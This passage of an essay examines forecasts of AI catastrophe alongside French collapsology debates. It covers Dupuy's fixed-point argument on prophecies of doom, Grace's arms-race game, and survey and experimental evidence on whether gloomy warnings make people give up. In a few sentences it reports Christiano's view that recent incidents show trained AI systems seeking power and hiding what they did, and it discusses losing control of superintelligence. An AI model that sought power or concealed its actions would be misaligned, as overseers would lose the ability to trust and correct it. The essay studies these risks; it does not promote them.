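Since then, events have favoured Christiano's view of how AI would develop, but have not settled how it will turn out. AI speeds up research at OpenAI but has not yet taken over anything, and models have misbehaved in ways that people could detect and study. But according to Hubinger, Anthropic still has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, despite all this experience. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and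 that most people could die. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's conditional claim than his 2022 list would suggest, though he still puts the overall risk over three years at 15%.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the risk far lower, at about 2.6%. He multiplies his estimates for five steps: a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe, a 30% chance that researchers then fail to fix it by other means, a 40% chance that people don't shut the project down after an alarming near miss, and an 80% chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone.

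Setting out the steps lets readers see where they disagree, but it also makes the result look more reliable than it is. A reader might think ordinary training is as likely to fail as to work, give researchers even odds of fixing the problem afterward, and put the chance that nobody shuts the project down at 60%. These modest changes raise the result to 10.8%, four times the original figure. The steps also depend on one another. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably a harder problem than it seemed, which lowers the chance that other methods will work.

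Another writer on the forum objected that Bentham's Bulldog is far more confident of a good outcome than the average expert, or than people he respects, such as Alexander. Since he admits that the future of AI is hard to predict, he has reason to avoid extreme confidence in either direction. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky. Even so, a 2.6% risk is significant, since few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing, and Bentham's Bulldog himself thinks the risk deserves serious work. He disputes the higher estimates, and therefore the case for an immediate halt.

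Mechanize is a start-up that sells training environments for AI agents and hopes to automate all work. Its founders complained that a book with such a title should be full of evidence but instead offers parables, analogies and a long piece of fiction. They said Yudkowsky and Soares neither state their premises clearly nor present a theory that data could falsify. Because the book makes a claim about what current training methods produce, the founders expected it to test that claim on current AI systems.

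If the final prediction came true, nobody would survive to confirm it. The same holds for a warning about any disaster that would kill all the witnesses, so this can't be a reason to ignore such warnings. People can test the intermediate claims, though, by checking whether training for success gives AI systems aims that their makers didn't intend. Christiano had long thought that such training could in theory lead AIs to seek power and hide what they had done, and he now says that the recent incidents suggest this is more than a theory.

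Mechanize is still right that advocates of near-certain doom can call an AI's bad behaviour an early sign, and can explain good behaviour by saying the AI is too weak to gain by behaving badly or is hiding its aims. People who reason this way should say in advance what behaviour would lower their estimate of the chance of doom. Christiano asked Yudkowsky for something similar in 2022, when he complained that Yudkowsky's predictions always seemed to apply at some later stage.

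### Amodei's warning against doomerism

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of powerful AI in which he also told readers to avoid doomerism. He used the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly for quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He wrote that some of the least sensible people had dominated the discussion in 2023 and 2024, using the language of religion or science fiction and calling for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this had made a backlash certain and turned AI risk into a polarized issue on which governments could do little.

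Amodei was objecting mainly to how people talk about the danger. His own estimate of 25% is higher than most of the figures that frightened the public in September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a passage in which Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he has heard the same people express fear in private.

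Yudkowsky and Soares do not fit the criticism that advocates see catastrophe as inevitable, because they say people can prevent it by not building the machine. The criticism does apply to their demand for a halt, which is certainly an extreme measure. Amodei has an obvious interest in opposing a halt, since it would end Anthropic's main business, but his claim about the backlash can be judged separately from his motives. The claim may describe 2024 well. However, Coxon's thread was as alarming as anything from that period, and senators on the left and right took it seriously.

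Someone who accepts Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that things go really badly could reasonably think it justifies an extreme measure. His case for carrying on therefore depends less on the size of the danger than on the familiar argument about less careful rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry about those rivals, which is why they want a treaty.

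## Whether holding a catastrophe certain leaves room to prevent it

Someone who says a catastrophe is certain and asks people to prevent it can seem to contradict herself, because a catastrophe that people can prevent is not certain. AI risk advocates who consider doom nearly certain face this objection, as the collapsologists did before them. Dupuy had been working on the problem since his 2002 book, and in 2020 he based his criticism of collapsology on it.

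### The prophet who hopes to be wrong

Hans Jonas's prophet of doom predicts a catastrophe in order to prevent it. Jonas added that it would be very unjust to mock such prophets when the worst never happens, since being wrong may be their achievement. Dupuy points out the awkward consequence that, to succeed, the prophet has to make a self-defeating prophecy, announcing a future that he knows will not happen, because his own words will prevent it.

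Ordinary warnings avoid this difficulty. Before a holiday weekend, the French traffic service Bison futé tells drivers which roads will be jammed. Some drivers then leave a day earlier, so the jam is smaller than forecast. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, because it described what would happen if drivers kept to their plans. A prophet, by contrast, claims to announce the one future that will actually happen.

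A prophet whom people believe changes what they do. Biblical prophets had great public prestige, unlike Cassandra, whom a god had condemned never to be heeded. To be right, such a prophet has to predict a future that his listeners will bring about, or at least not prevent, once they have heard him. Mathematicians call this looking for a fixed point. Dupuy admits that it involves some cunning, because the prophet pretends to read a settled future when he has worked out how his audience will react.

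A group can also do this openly, for itself. Dupuy's example is the French five-year plan. Planners used research and consultation to describe a future that people would want and could believe in. A steelmaker might build a new mill because the plan projected demand for steel, and a carmaker might expand because the plan projected the supply. Everyone treated the planned future as settled while knowing that it depended on what they did.

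A forecast of a future people want can come true because they believe it. But forecasting a disaster makes people try to avoid it, and if they succeed, the forecast was false. Dupuy's prophet of doom therefore has to find a forecast that comes true because people believe it, even though he is speaking to prevent a disaster.

### Cochet's fixed trajectory

Dupuy thinks the collapsologists never address this problem. They only announce a future that does not depend on what anyone does. He cites the two sentences in Yves Cochet's 2019 book that call the collapse certain around 2030 and say that people can now alter its course only marginally. Dupuy thinks the collapsologists have real influence over public opinion but do not see that they could use it to escape the catastrophe, so their influence merely adds to the panic.

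He also objects when some collapsologists credit him with saying that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they hold it to be certain, an idea he calls absurd. He wanted people to treat the future as necessary, meaning that whatever happens could not have failed to happen. A group can agree to adopt that view, as the French planners did, and still know that its actions produce the future. Certainty, by contrast, is a conclusion from evidence, and someone who concludes that a collapse is certain has no obvious reason to keep trying to prevent it.

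Dupuy quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that people's certainty of war helps bring it about, while people who are certain of peace grow careless and drift into war. Jaspers held that only those who see the danger and never forget it can act rationally. Dupuy puts the collapsologists in the first group and cheerful optimists in the second. Theys makes a similar complaint on behalf of professional foresight in *Prospective, catastrophe et collapsologie*, arguing that anyone who announces a collapse as certain undermines all the reasons for trying to avoid it.

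Cochet (2017), in *Les trente-trois prochaines années sur Terre*, wrote that the next thirty-three years were broadly "already written". He expected a collapse by about 2030, then a decade of bare survival amid epidemics, famines and wars, and the start of a renewal in the 2040s for the surviving half of humanity. He compared the Earth system to an automaton that no human force could control. Yet he also wrote that he and his colleagues had never stopped trying to avoid the catastrophe and still believed in politics.

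These statements conflict if "catastrophe" means the collapse itself. They are easier to reconcile if it means the suffering and deaths, which Cochet wanted to minimize. He proposed using the last years of plentiful energy and metal to make millions of durable bicycles and horse-drawn carts. On this reading, he is a fatalist about the collapse but not about how many people it kills.

Cochet bases the inevitability of collapse on social psychology as well as physics. He says that governments could have changed course decades earlier, but that a constant of social psychology now keeps people from being convinced in time. His forecast therefore accounts for the public's reaction, which he expects to be too little and too late. In Dupuy's terms, Cochet has found a fixed point by assuming that, like Cassandra, he will not be believed. He and Dupuy therefore disagree partly about whether people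 listen. Theys cites a poll from December 2019 in which six in ten French people thought that civilization might collapse. Many had therefore heard some version of the message, but giving up cars for carts takes much more than thinking a collapse possible.

The evidence for the date is weaker than the word "certain" implies. According to Theys, the expectation of a collapse between 2025 and 2030 comes largely from a 2008 article by Graham Turner, who compared the Club of Rome's old projections with what had happened since. Turner found that the economy, and later the population, would most probably begin to shrink from 2030 unless people reacted quickly. This result also depends on the assumption that extraction becomes much more expensive once people have used half of the non-renewable resources. Cochet presented this conditional probability as a certainty. He had called collapse probable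 in 2025, and that year has passed without one.

Other collapsologists were uneasy about Cochet's confidence. In an interview with IHU Unisinos (2022), Pablo Servigne said he thought his book had irritated many people by describing a single scenario as certain. But Servigne and Stevens had themselves written, in a line that Sesame quotes, that there was not really any alternative to collapse.

### Two calculations

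Numbers make the logic easier to follow. Those below are invented and only illustrate it.

Suppose a campaigner thinks that humanity is doomed without a treaty and safe with one. She gives the treaty a 5% chance, so she puts the chance of doom at 95%. If her movement can raise the treaty's chances to 10%, the chance of doom falls to 90%. That reduction is as valuable as lowering a risk from 10% to 5%. With about eight billion people alive, either would save an average of 400 million lives. If the chance of doom is 100% whatever the movement does, its work has no such value.

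A high p(doom) is therefore not in itself a reason to give up. Whether to act depends on how much the action would change that probability, which p(doom) alone does not measure.

The second calculation adds the effect of the forecast on people who hear it. A forecaster announces that the chance of catastrophe is *p*, and everyone believes her. While *p* is below 0.8, a higher figure makes people try harder, so the real chance becomes 0.9 − 0.8*p*. Once *p* reaches 0.8, people give up and the real chance returns to 0.9.

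| Announced and believed | Real chance afterward |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 30% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 34% |
| 79% | About 27% |
| 80% or more | 90% |

Two forecasts of the same threat remain true after people have reacted to them. A forecast of 50% mobilizes people, which lowers the risk to 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, while a forecast of 90% paralyses them and the risk stays at 90%. A forecaster who announces 90% can later show that she was right, but she would have been just as right, and far more useful, if she had said 50%.

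The table also includes the case of Jonas's prophet. Announcing a risk of 79% does the most good, but the forecast is then badly wrong, because the real risk falls to about 27%. It is also dangerous, because a slightly higher figure would make everyone despair. Jaspers's two errors can also happen in succession. If the forecaster first says 10%, people relax and the real risk is 82%. If she then honestly corrects her figure to 82%, they give up and the risk rises to 90%.

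This argument depends on the assumption that people give up at a threshold. Without it, the line would continue downward and 50% would be the only fixed point. Whether people behave this way is an empirical question.

### A future that contains the disaster and its avoidance

Dupuy denies that anyone can assign probabilities to a necessary future, because probabilities describe alternatives, such as a war happening or not happening, and a necessary future has none. This creates a problem for his own method. In such a future, whatever never happens was always impossible, so if people avoid the catastrophe, it was never possible and they had no reason to fear it.

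His remedy is to announce a future in which the catastrophe both happens, which deters people, and does not happen, which gives them hope. He borrows the term "indeterminacy" from quantum mechanics, where a system can be in two states at once, though he does not want to press the analogy. He adds that the catastrophe should have as little weight as possible in this future, and an infinitesimal weight if it is a world nuclear war.

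Dupuy offers two models to make this easier to picture. One is the near miss. The world came very close to nuclear war dozens of times during and after the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that deterrence did not work and that "we lucked out". Dupuy suggests that the repeated scares may themselves have protected people by keeping them from growing used to the danger. He recalls that his daughter flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before a plane on the same route disappeared at sea. People don't think about the planes that land safely every day, but in a near miss they can see the disaster that did not take place.

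The other model comes from Philip K. Dick's story *Minority Report*, in which three seers predict crimes so that the police can stop them. When the seers disagree, the majority view becomes the official prediction, with the dissent attached. Dupuy thinks a prophecy of doom should likewise announce that people will avoid the disaster, while showing the disaster faintly in the background.

The near miss is the more useful model because it removes the contradiction. A society could agree to expect a long series of narrow escapes, stay alert because of them, and so make the expectation come true. But McNamara credits luck for the wars that did not happen, while Dupuy credits vigilance, and the record is consistent with both explanations. Narrow escapes are also dangerous. If each had a 2% chance of ending in war, thirty of them would carry about a 45% chance of at least one war, so the accident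 that Dupuy's formula treats as an exception could be almost as likely as not.

Dupuy would object to that sum, but without probabilities his method gives little help in choosing between ways of reducing a danger. A government deciding whether to inspect data centres or train more safety researchers needs to know which would reduce the danger more, and it cannot work that out from an infinitesimal weight. The method is better suited to keeping people's attention on the danger.

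It is also unclear who could believe such an announcement. Most people who hear that a disaster will and will not happen will take it to mean that it might, which is an ordinary warning like Bison futé's and involves no paradox. Dupuy wants more than a warning because, in his view, people who know a disaster is possible still do not believe in it. The case for his remedy therefore depends on a claim about psychology as well as on logic.

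### The case that the quarrel is a misunderstanding

Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, re-examine Dupuy's criticism of Servigne and Stevens and conclude that it is largely unfounded. They agree that the two positions differ in theory, since Dupuy wants the catastrophe to stay indeterminate and objects when collapsologists treat it as guaranteed by scientific data and models.

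Declerck and Macraigne then examine what each side takes a catastrophe to be. They find that the collapsologists misread Dupuy when they took up his ideas, and that he misread them when he rejected theirs. As an alternative, they turn to Gaston Berger, a founder of French foresight studies, who distinguished events from situations.

Berger's distinction suggests one reason the two sides may have misunderstood each other. A nuclear war is an event that either begins on a particular day or never happens, so the aim is to prevent it. When a country's food, power and hospitals become unreliable, that is a situation, which may last for decades and be better or worse depending on what people do. Someone can be sure that such a situation is coming and still be able to affect how bad it gets. Six French researchers, including the climatologist Jean Jouzel, described something similar in an article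 quoted by Le Monde. They wrote that a collapse was possible but not certain, and that there would probably be several partial collapses, which together could make a decent human life impossible.

This defence works well for Servigne and Stevens, who hoped to soften a collapse they did not expect to stop, but less well for Cochet, who gave a date and said that almost nothing could change the course. Dupuy's criticism is strongest against Cochet, which is perhaps why Dupuy quotes him.

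### What each side in the AI debate holds inevitable

Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about superintelligence is conditional, like a label on a bottle of poison that says anyone who drinks it will die. Nobody calls such a label fatalistic, because people can leave the bottle closed. Logically, Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Bison futé than to Jonas's prophet. They could be completely certain of their claim and still consistently demand a treaty.

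Whether people can avoid building the technology is therefore a separate question from whether they can avoid a catastrophe once it exists.

| | A catastrophe is avoidable once the technology exists | A catastrophe is not avoidable once it exists |
|---|---|---|
| **People can avoid building it** | Slow down, agree on standards and build carefully (Christiano) | Do not build it (Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025) |
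| **Someone will build it anyway** | Build it first and more safely (many AI developers) | Prevention is hopeless (close to Yudkowsky in 2022; Cochet on industrial collapse) |

Developers who say that someone else will build AI anyway treat its arrival as inevitable, but they hope to control it. Yudkowsky and Soares are hopeful, or at least not resigned, about stopping it, but fatalistic about controlling it. Each side accuses the other of treating a choice as inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this on the question of building AI, and the developers are right on the question of controlling it.

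Between 2022 and 2025, Yudkowsky became more willing to ask governments for a measure he had once thought hopeless, though his view of what AGI would do hardly changed. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes, in a note, a 2022 passage in which he wrote that people could not just decide not to build AGI "because GPUs are everywhere". GPUs are the chips that companies use to train AI. The one exception he allowed was a complete halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth. The treaty that he and Soares proposed in 2025 is an attempt at roughly that kind of halt.

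Cochet fits the last category in a different way. Industrial civilization already exists, so nobody can refuse to build it, and he thinks it is too late to change its course.

The table's categories are crude, since most people hold these views by degrees. The table also leaves out people who would not count a world without the technology as safe. Dupuy (2022), in *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, points out that Nick Bostrom's concept of existential risk covers both human extinction and humanity surviving without ever getting beyond its present condition. People who share this view think developing advanced AI is extremely dangerous, but they think never developing it would also be a catastrophe, so they can support a delay but not a permanent ban.

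### How the charge of fatalism applies to developers

Katja Grace, a researcher who runs surveys of AI experts, wrote her essay in December 2022, mainly for other people in AI safety. She had noticed that they would spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, but dismiss stopping dangerous AI as unrealistic because it would require coordinating many people. She called this a "can't do attitude" and wrote that if Yudkowsky had approached the technical problem that way in 2005, he would have given up at the first obstacles.

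Grace's argument applies with more force to companies that justify building AI by saying that others will. She denies that technology follows a fixed path. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed half a million people a year. Biologists working on recombinant DNA organized a moratorium on their own research. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or human genetic modification, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. People held all these technologies back out of concern for safety or ethics, sometimes giving up a great deal.

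The list shows that restraint is common, but not that it would work for AI. Cloning a person gives a government little power over its rivals, and the countries that most wanted nuclear weapons built them. Companies have also built much stronger AI in the four years since Grace wrote. This is evidence that the pressure to build is strong, but weaker evidence that nobody could resist it, since by her account even the people who feared AI most had hardly tried.

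Grace's most useful argument uses a simple game in which two developers each decide whether to build. A developer loses one unit by building, and one who builds alone takes the other's ten units. This is an ordinary arms race, in which building is always the better choice. Grace then adds a chance that if anyone builds, both lose ten units in a disaster. At a 50% chance, a lone builder can expect to lose one unit, so it is better to hold back if the rival does. But if the rival builds, a developer loses ten units by holding back and can expect to lose only six by building.

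With the same payoffs and a chance of disaster *d*, a builder whose rival holds back can expect 9 − 20*d*, which is a gain only if *d* is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is better until *d* reaches 90%. Grace stresses that her numbers are made up, and extinction is surely worse than losing ten units. If the loss is a hundred units, the first threshold falls to about 8%, while the second stays at 90%.

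Hinton, Amodei and Alexander put the danger between those thresholds, where each developer should build only if it expects the other to. The case for building therefore depends entirely on the claim that someone else will build it anyway. That claim is self-fulfilling. If both developers believe it, both build, and if neither does, both hold back, so either belief proves correct. These two outcomes are fixed points of the kind in Dupuy's argument. An executive who tells the world that nobody can stop the race is doing what Dupuy accused the collapsologists of doing, except that she is also taking part in the race.

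If the risk of death is above 90%, a rival's decision gives no reason to build AI. Grace likewise concludes that anyone who thinks misaligned AI means near-certain death has no reason to race just because others are building it. Belief in near-certain doom leaves less excuse for carrying on than any other view in the debate, though it is often considered the most fatalistic.

A developer could reasonably reply that the game treats both builders as equally dangerous, whereas a careful company that finishes first might lower the risk. That is possible, but only if the company is right about how careful it is and its entry doesn't make the others hurry. Grace also tried a more detailed model in which a rival puts everything into speed and can use half of the first player's safety work. Even with only a 7% chance that an unaligned system would cause doom, the first player did best by putting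 all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of winning.

The other reply is stronger. The game assumes that both players see the same danger, but a rival who puts the risk at 1% will build AI regardless of what the others do. Grace compares dangerous AI to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because hardly anyone wants to do it. Dangerous AI could be avoided the same way only if nearly everyone agreed that it was not worth building. As long as some capable developers disagree, somebody has to persuade them or stop them by law. But that is a political obstacle, and a company that calls it insurmountable should explain what it has done to overcome it.

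Dupuy describes a related habit among investors, drawing on the financier Peter Thiel. Suppose an investor senses that the economy has only a 10% chance of avoiding a great catastrophe, and that a share will be worth $100 if it does. He should pay at most $10. But he refuses to think about the catastrophe, since nothing would matter afterward, and considers only futures in which he is still in business. In all of those the share is worth $100, so he pays close to that. His hidden expectation of disaster makes him behave like an extreme optimist. An AI developer who thinks humanity's only chance is for her company to win may likewise plan for that future as though it were assured. Yudkowsky warned his own readers against assuming that their long shots would work.

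### Putting off what seems certain

People can also delay a catastrophe they can't prevent, rather than submit to it. Medicine is worthwhile even though everyone dies eventually. Grace thinks that people who worry about AI often overlook this and treat any delay that can't last forever as worthless. She argues that even if great efforts gained only a year or two, researchers could use the time, relations between governments might improve, and the public might change its mind and allow more time.

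Dupuy illustrates a danger of delay with a story from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor sets out in thick fog across a body of water that may be a pond, a lake or an ocean. He knows that he will reach the far shore, but not when. The longer he sails without seeing it, the more reason he has to think it is still far away. For example, if only a quarter of the waters that are at least a given width are at least twice that width, a sailor who has seen no shore after ten days can expect to sail ten more on average. After a hundred days, he can expect another hundred. He is therefore most confident that the shore is far away just before it appears.

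Mandelbrot was thinking of financial bubbles, which are certain to burst at an unknown date. Investors who grow more confident each month are reasoning correctly from what they know, but the crash still surprises them. If an AI treaty prevented disaster for ten years, a government would face the same temptation to conclude that it had never needed the treaty.

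## Evidence on whether expecting catastrophe makes people give up

The charge of despair holds that expecting a catastrophe causes people to do less to prevent it. The French critics supported this claim with stories of distressed readers, and Pinker cited a survey in which pessimism was correlated with a retreat into private life. Defenders of collapsology pointed to busy activists as counterexamples.

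To settle whether expecting catastrophe makes people give up, a researcher would have to give some people a reason to expect one, leave similar people alone, and compare what the two groups did. Psychologists have run similar experiments with climate messages. Sociologists who study believers in collapse cannot run such experiments, but they have spent far more time with people who actually hold the belief.

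### People in the collapse networks

From 2012 to 2017 the anthropologist Jean Chamel did fieldwork in informal networks that combined ecological catastrophism with alternative spirituality. He took part in their activities, interviewed people and collected what they said and wrote. His *Fin du monde et effondrement de soi* (2024) reports that people often became aware of a coming collapse during a personal crisis, such as burnout, a separation, unemployment or illness. The idea of a collapsing world could then explain or justify unhappiness that each had been living through alone.

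This complicates the charge of despair, because some readers may have been depressed before they read about collapse. Suppose a woman loses her job, becomes depressed and then reads Servigne and Stevens. Someone who meets her a month later may blame the book for a depression that began before she read it. The book may have made her depression worse, or it may have made her feel less alone. Chamel's fieldwork cannot show how often each happens, because he set out to explain where collapsology came from and left its later, much larger public to other researchers.

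The activists Luc Semal studied are clearer examples of people who expected a catastrophe and took up local projects or politics. Bello and Tasset add that learning about peak oil often prompted this activism, but mainly among people with time to spare, such as students, recent graduates without children and pensioners. A parent with two jobs might be just as frightened but have no time to get involved. What people do after a warning therefore depends partly on circumstances unrelated to how hopeful the warning was.

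Bello and Tasset also doubt that Totnes, the Transition movement's model town, is typical of the movement. It has been a centre of New Age culture since the 1970s and draws "pilgrims" from abroad, and other research suggests that ordinary Transition groups achieve much less.

The sociologist Cyprien Tasset has studied people who discuss collapse on social media, whom he calls the "effondrés anonymes", a name that echoes Alcoholics Anonymous. *Est-il trop tard pour l'effondrement*, which he co-wrote, asks researchers to document what the idea of collapse does to people and what they do with it. According to Chamel, Tasset thought that academics who responded to a social fact by scolding were bound to lose.

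Tasset's subjects included members of Adrastia, an association that openly expects a general collapse. Futuribles' *Les communautés de l'effondrement* gives it 275 members, while its Facebook group had more than 14,000 subscribers, or about fifty for each member. Some subscribers were surely active elsewhere, but following a Facebook group takes little effort, and many may have done nothing more.

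*Is it necessary to ‘warn of the end of the time’*, a study of Facebook groups about collapse, explicitly rejects the charge that warning of collapse discourages people from acting. It describes the groups as places of shared exploration, where people find new things to do more often than they sink into dismay. This is useful evidence about people who keep posting, but the study would miss anyone who lost heart after reading about collapse and closed their account.

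Loïc Steffan, who studies the movement, posted a questionnaire in collapse groups on Facebook in the autumn of 2018 and received about a thousand replies. Four in five respondents thought the collapse had already begun. Almost all (98%) said people should develop practical skills such as permaculture or first aid, and 62% wanted to learn to defend themselves. Some 58% described their way of life as fairly green, meaning they cycled, took public transport or ate less meat. Their politics were more divided. About 31% voted well to the left and 12% for a green party, but 28% abstained or leaned towards anarchism.

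By their own account, these respondents had mostly not given up. They were more willing to learn to grow food than to vote, which is roughly what Tanuro and the Larrères complained about. But Steffan recorded what people said about themselves, and people can approve of permaculture without practising it. Steffan cautioned in *Quelques éléments sur la collapsologie, les collapsonautes et les collapsosophes* that a full portrait of the movement would require more surveys.

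All this research misses people who lost interest, the same weakness that Bello and Tasset found in Semal's study. People in distress may also be more likely to look for a forum where others will understand them, which would bias the results in the opposite direction.

Ifop's *La France patrie de la collapsologie* (2020) suggests that members of the forums were not typical of the French people who expected a collapse. It compares its representative sample with a study of forum members, which found that 60% were men, 65% lived in cities and most were highly educated.

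### Believers outside the forums

*Les récits de l'effondrement* (Canabate, 2020), a report for the French ecology ministry, cites an Ifop poll from November 2019 in which 65% of respondents agreed that civilization as we know it would collapse in the coming years. Expecting a collapse was not enough to make people either give up or act, since most of the country did not give up and the association Adrastia had only 275 members. Agreeing with a poll statement probably changes very little in a person's life, as Dupuy would have predicted.

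A survey from October 2019 addresses the question more directly. Pierre-Éric Sutter, Steffan and Dylan Michot had psychology students interview people face to face in ten French cities. They kept 998 interviews and sorted the respondents into four types.

| Type | Share | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Active optimists | 29.5% | Take the threat of collapse seriously and act with others |
| Passive pessimists | 26.2% | Know about the problems but think all is lost, so do nothing |
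| Passive optimists | 24.1% | See little reason to worry and expect technology to provide the answer |
| Active pessimists | 20.2% | Expect a collapse and prepare alone or in very small groups |

About a quarter of these city dwellers fit the charge of despair, many more than the forums suggest. But they are a minority of those who take the danger seriously. About two in three of those who are not passive optimists describe themselves as active. Two-fifths of these active people prepare mainly for themselves, which is the retreat from public life that Treillet feared.

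The survey can't show that pessimism made anyone passive, because it used people's belief in action to define its types. People who do nothing may also say that all is lost because that is a respectable excuse.

### The 63-country experiment

The largest experiment on the question concerns climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group, which read a literary passage. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is very probably an effect of the exercise.

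The researchers then measured participants' belief in climate change, their support for climate policies, whether they said they would share a climate fact on social media, and how much work they did to have trees planted. The work was a deliberately dull task in which participants could search screens full of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a tree. People finished an average of 5.2 pages, and the project planted 333,333 trees.

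The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise, and increased it even among people who doubted climate change. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees, with a drop of less than one page per person. In their summary for Scientific American, the researchers wrote that the message had no overall effect on belief or support for policy. Among people who were initially doubtful or unsure about climate change, the message lowered support for policy.

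This is consistent with a modest form of the charge of despair, that frightened people share their fear and then do less. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that a message about so vast a problem may make planting a tree seem futile. But three other exercises also seemed to reduce tree planting, and one of them, writing a letter to a child about what one is doing for the climate, does not encourage despair. The four exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and the tree task always came last, so many participants may have run out of patience. Some of the negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for time, so tiredness may not be the whole explanation.

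The experiment also tested a milder message than the collapsologists'. The message described how bad the effects of climate change would be, so it tested the effect of fear. Testing the effect of fatalism would require a text like Cochet's. A few minutes at a screen also can't reproduce the experience of losing sleep over a book for two months.

In a linked study, researchers asked members of the public and academics, including behavioural scientists, to predict the American results. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work. This is a reason for some suspicion of confident claims about how gloom affects people, including those of Pinker and the French critics.

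Spampatti and Doell (2025), in *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, looked more closely at the 5,167 people who had read the gloomy message. They rated eight emotions before and after reading it. Anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt rose, and people who felt more of these emotions did more on every measure, including the online task. More indifferent people did less, while helplessness was much more weakly related to what people did.

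This finding and the main result can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The main experiment compares people who read the message with people who did not. Spampatti and Doell compare readers with one another, and those who became most upset may already have cared most about the climate. Their finding therefore doesn't show that upsetting people makes them act, but it does count against the simple view that bad news makes people feel helpless and that feeling helpless stops them from acting.

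### Later experiments on climate messages

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the 63-country experiment, but it did not repeat the gloomy message. It tested seventeen messages on 31,324 US residents and focused on political and collective action. Participants could write a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered, or give money to an environmental organization.

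The control group's results show why intentions should be considered separately from actions. About 65% said they would attend a climate march, but only 41% wrote the letter and 22% reported signing up for a climate organization's newsletter.

The most consistently effective message described successful campaigns and told readers that taking part would make them happier and bring them closer to other people. It raised combined scores for public campaigning by 10 percentage points and for political action by 6, though both scores count promises as well as actions. A message that paired rising seas and stronger hurricanes with possible solutions did less well.

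Other messages did better on the two real acts. An appeal to patriotism raised the odds of writing the letter by 27%, which would take the control group's 41% to about 47%. The best message for donations asked Americans to fight the pollution of their sacred landscapes "before it is too late", and raised the average gift by 7% of the maximum. That message is a kind of alarm, since it warns of a loss and a deadline, but it presents the loss as one that readers can still prevent. Goldwert and colleagues wrote to participants again two weeks later, but too few replied to show whether any of the effects lasted.

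Smaller studies point in several directions:

- Schunk and Zipperle (2026), in *Feeling guilty, anxious or still hopeful*, showed 301 students videos that made them feel hopeful, anxious or guilty about the climate, then let them donate to groups that cut emissions. The guilt video increased donations. Students who felt anxious were less likely to give larger sums to distant beneficiaries.
- In *Fear emotion reduces reported mitigation behavior in adolescents*, pupils who saw frightening videos with a climate lecture reported doing less for the climate than pupils who only heard the lecture. Hopeful videos made no significant difference to what pupils reported. The outcome was the pupils' own account of their behaviour.
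- Hart, Soroka and Hiaeshutter-Rice studied emails from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. SciCommBites' *Climate Doom Sometimes Works* reports that people opened and clicked on the gloomier ones more. They were already on the group's mailing list, and nobody had assigned the tone at random.

Opening an email and sharing a post are the easiest of these acts, and gloom is associated with more of both. Results are mixed for acts that take time or money, and the kind of emotion seems to matter. Guilt made the students more generous, perhaps because it implies that a person could have acted differently. A warning that names who is responsible and what they can still change might therefore work differently from one that only describes the disaster, though none of these experiments compares the two directly.

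### Warnings about AI

It is hard to find an experiment that measures what people do after hearing that AI may kill everyone. The closest thing is a survey at a public talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, partly with counterarguments Kestin had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions at the end.

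*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people present, who answered the same questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers moved most, with 9 of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them.

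Before Soares's talk, which gave one of the gloomiest forecasts in the field, 73% of the audience strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 85% did. If the talk had persuaded people that prevention was pointless, this figure would probably have fallen.

They did not have to act on their answers, though. Ticking "strongly agree" is even easier than sharing a post, and the 63-country experiment suggests the same message can affect easy and hard acts differently. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some people may have wanted to please the speaker, who was one of the two researchers. The question about risk described a future in which companies went largely unimpeded, so someone who answered 95% might still have been hopeful about a ban.

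According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of public attitudes to EU rules, people who saw AI as a risk had more politically charged views on regulation, and more closely linked concerns, than people who saw it as an opportunity. This is weak evidence against the claim that fear depoliticizes AI. But the analysis covers opinions at only one point in time, and people with strong political views may be quicker to see a new technology as a threat.

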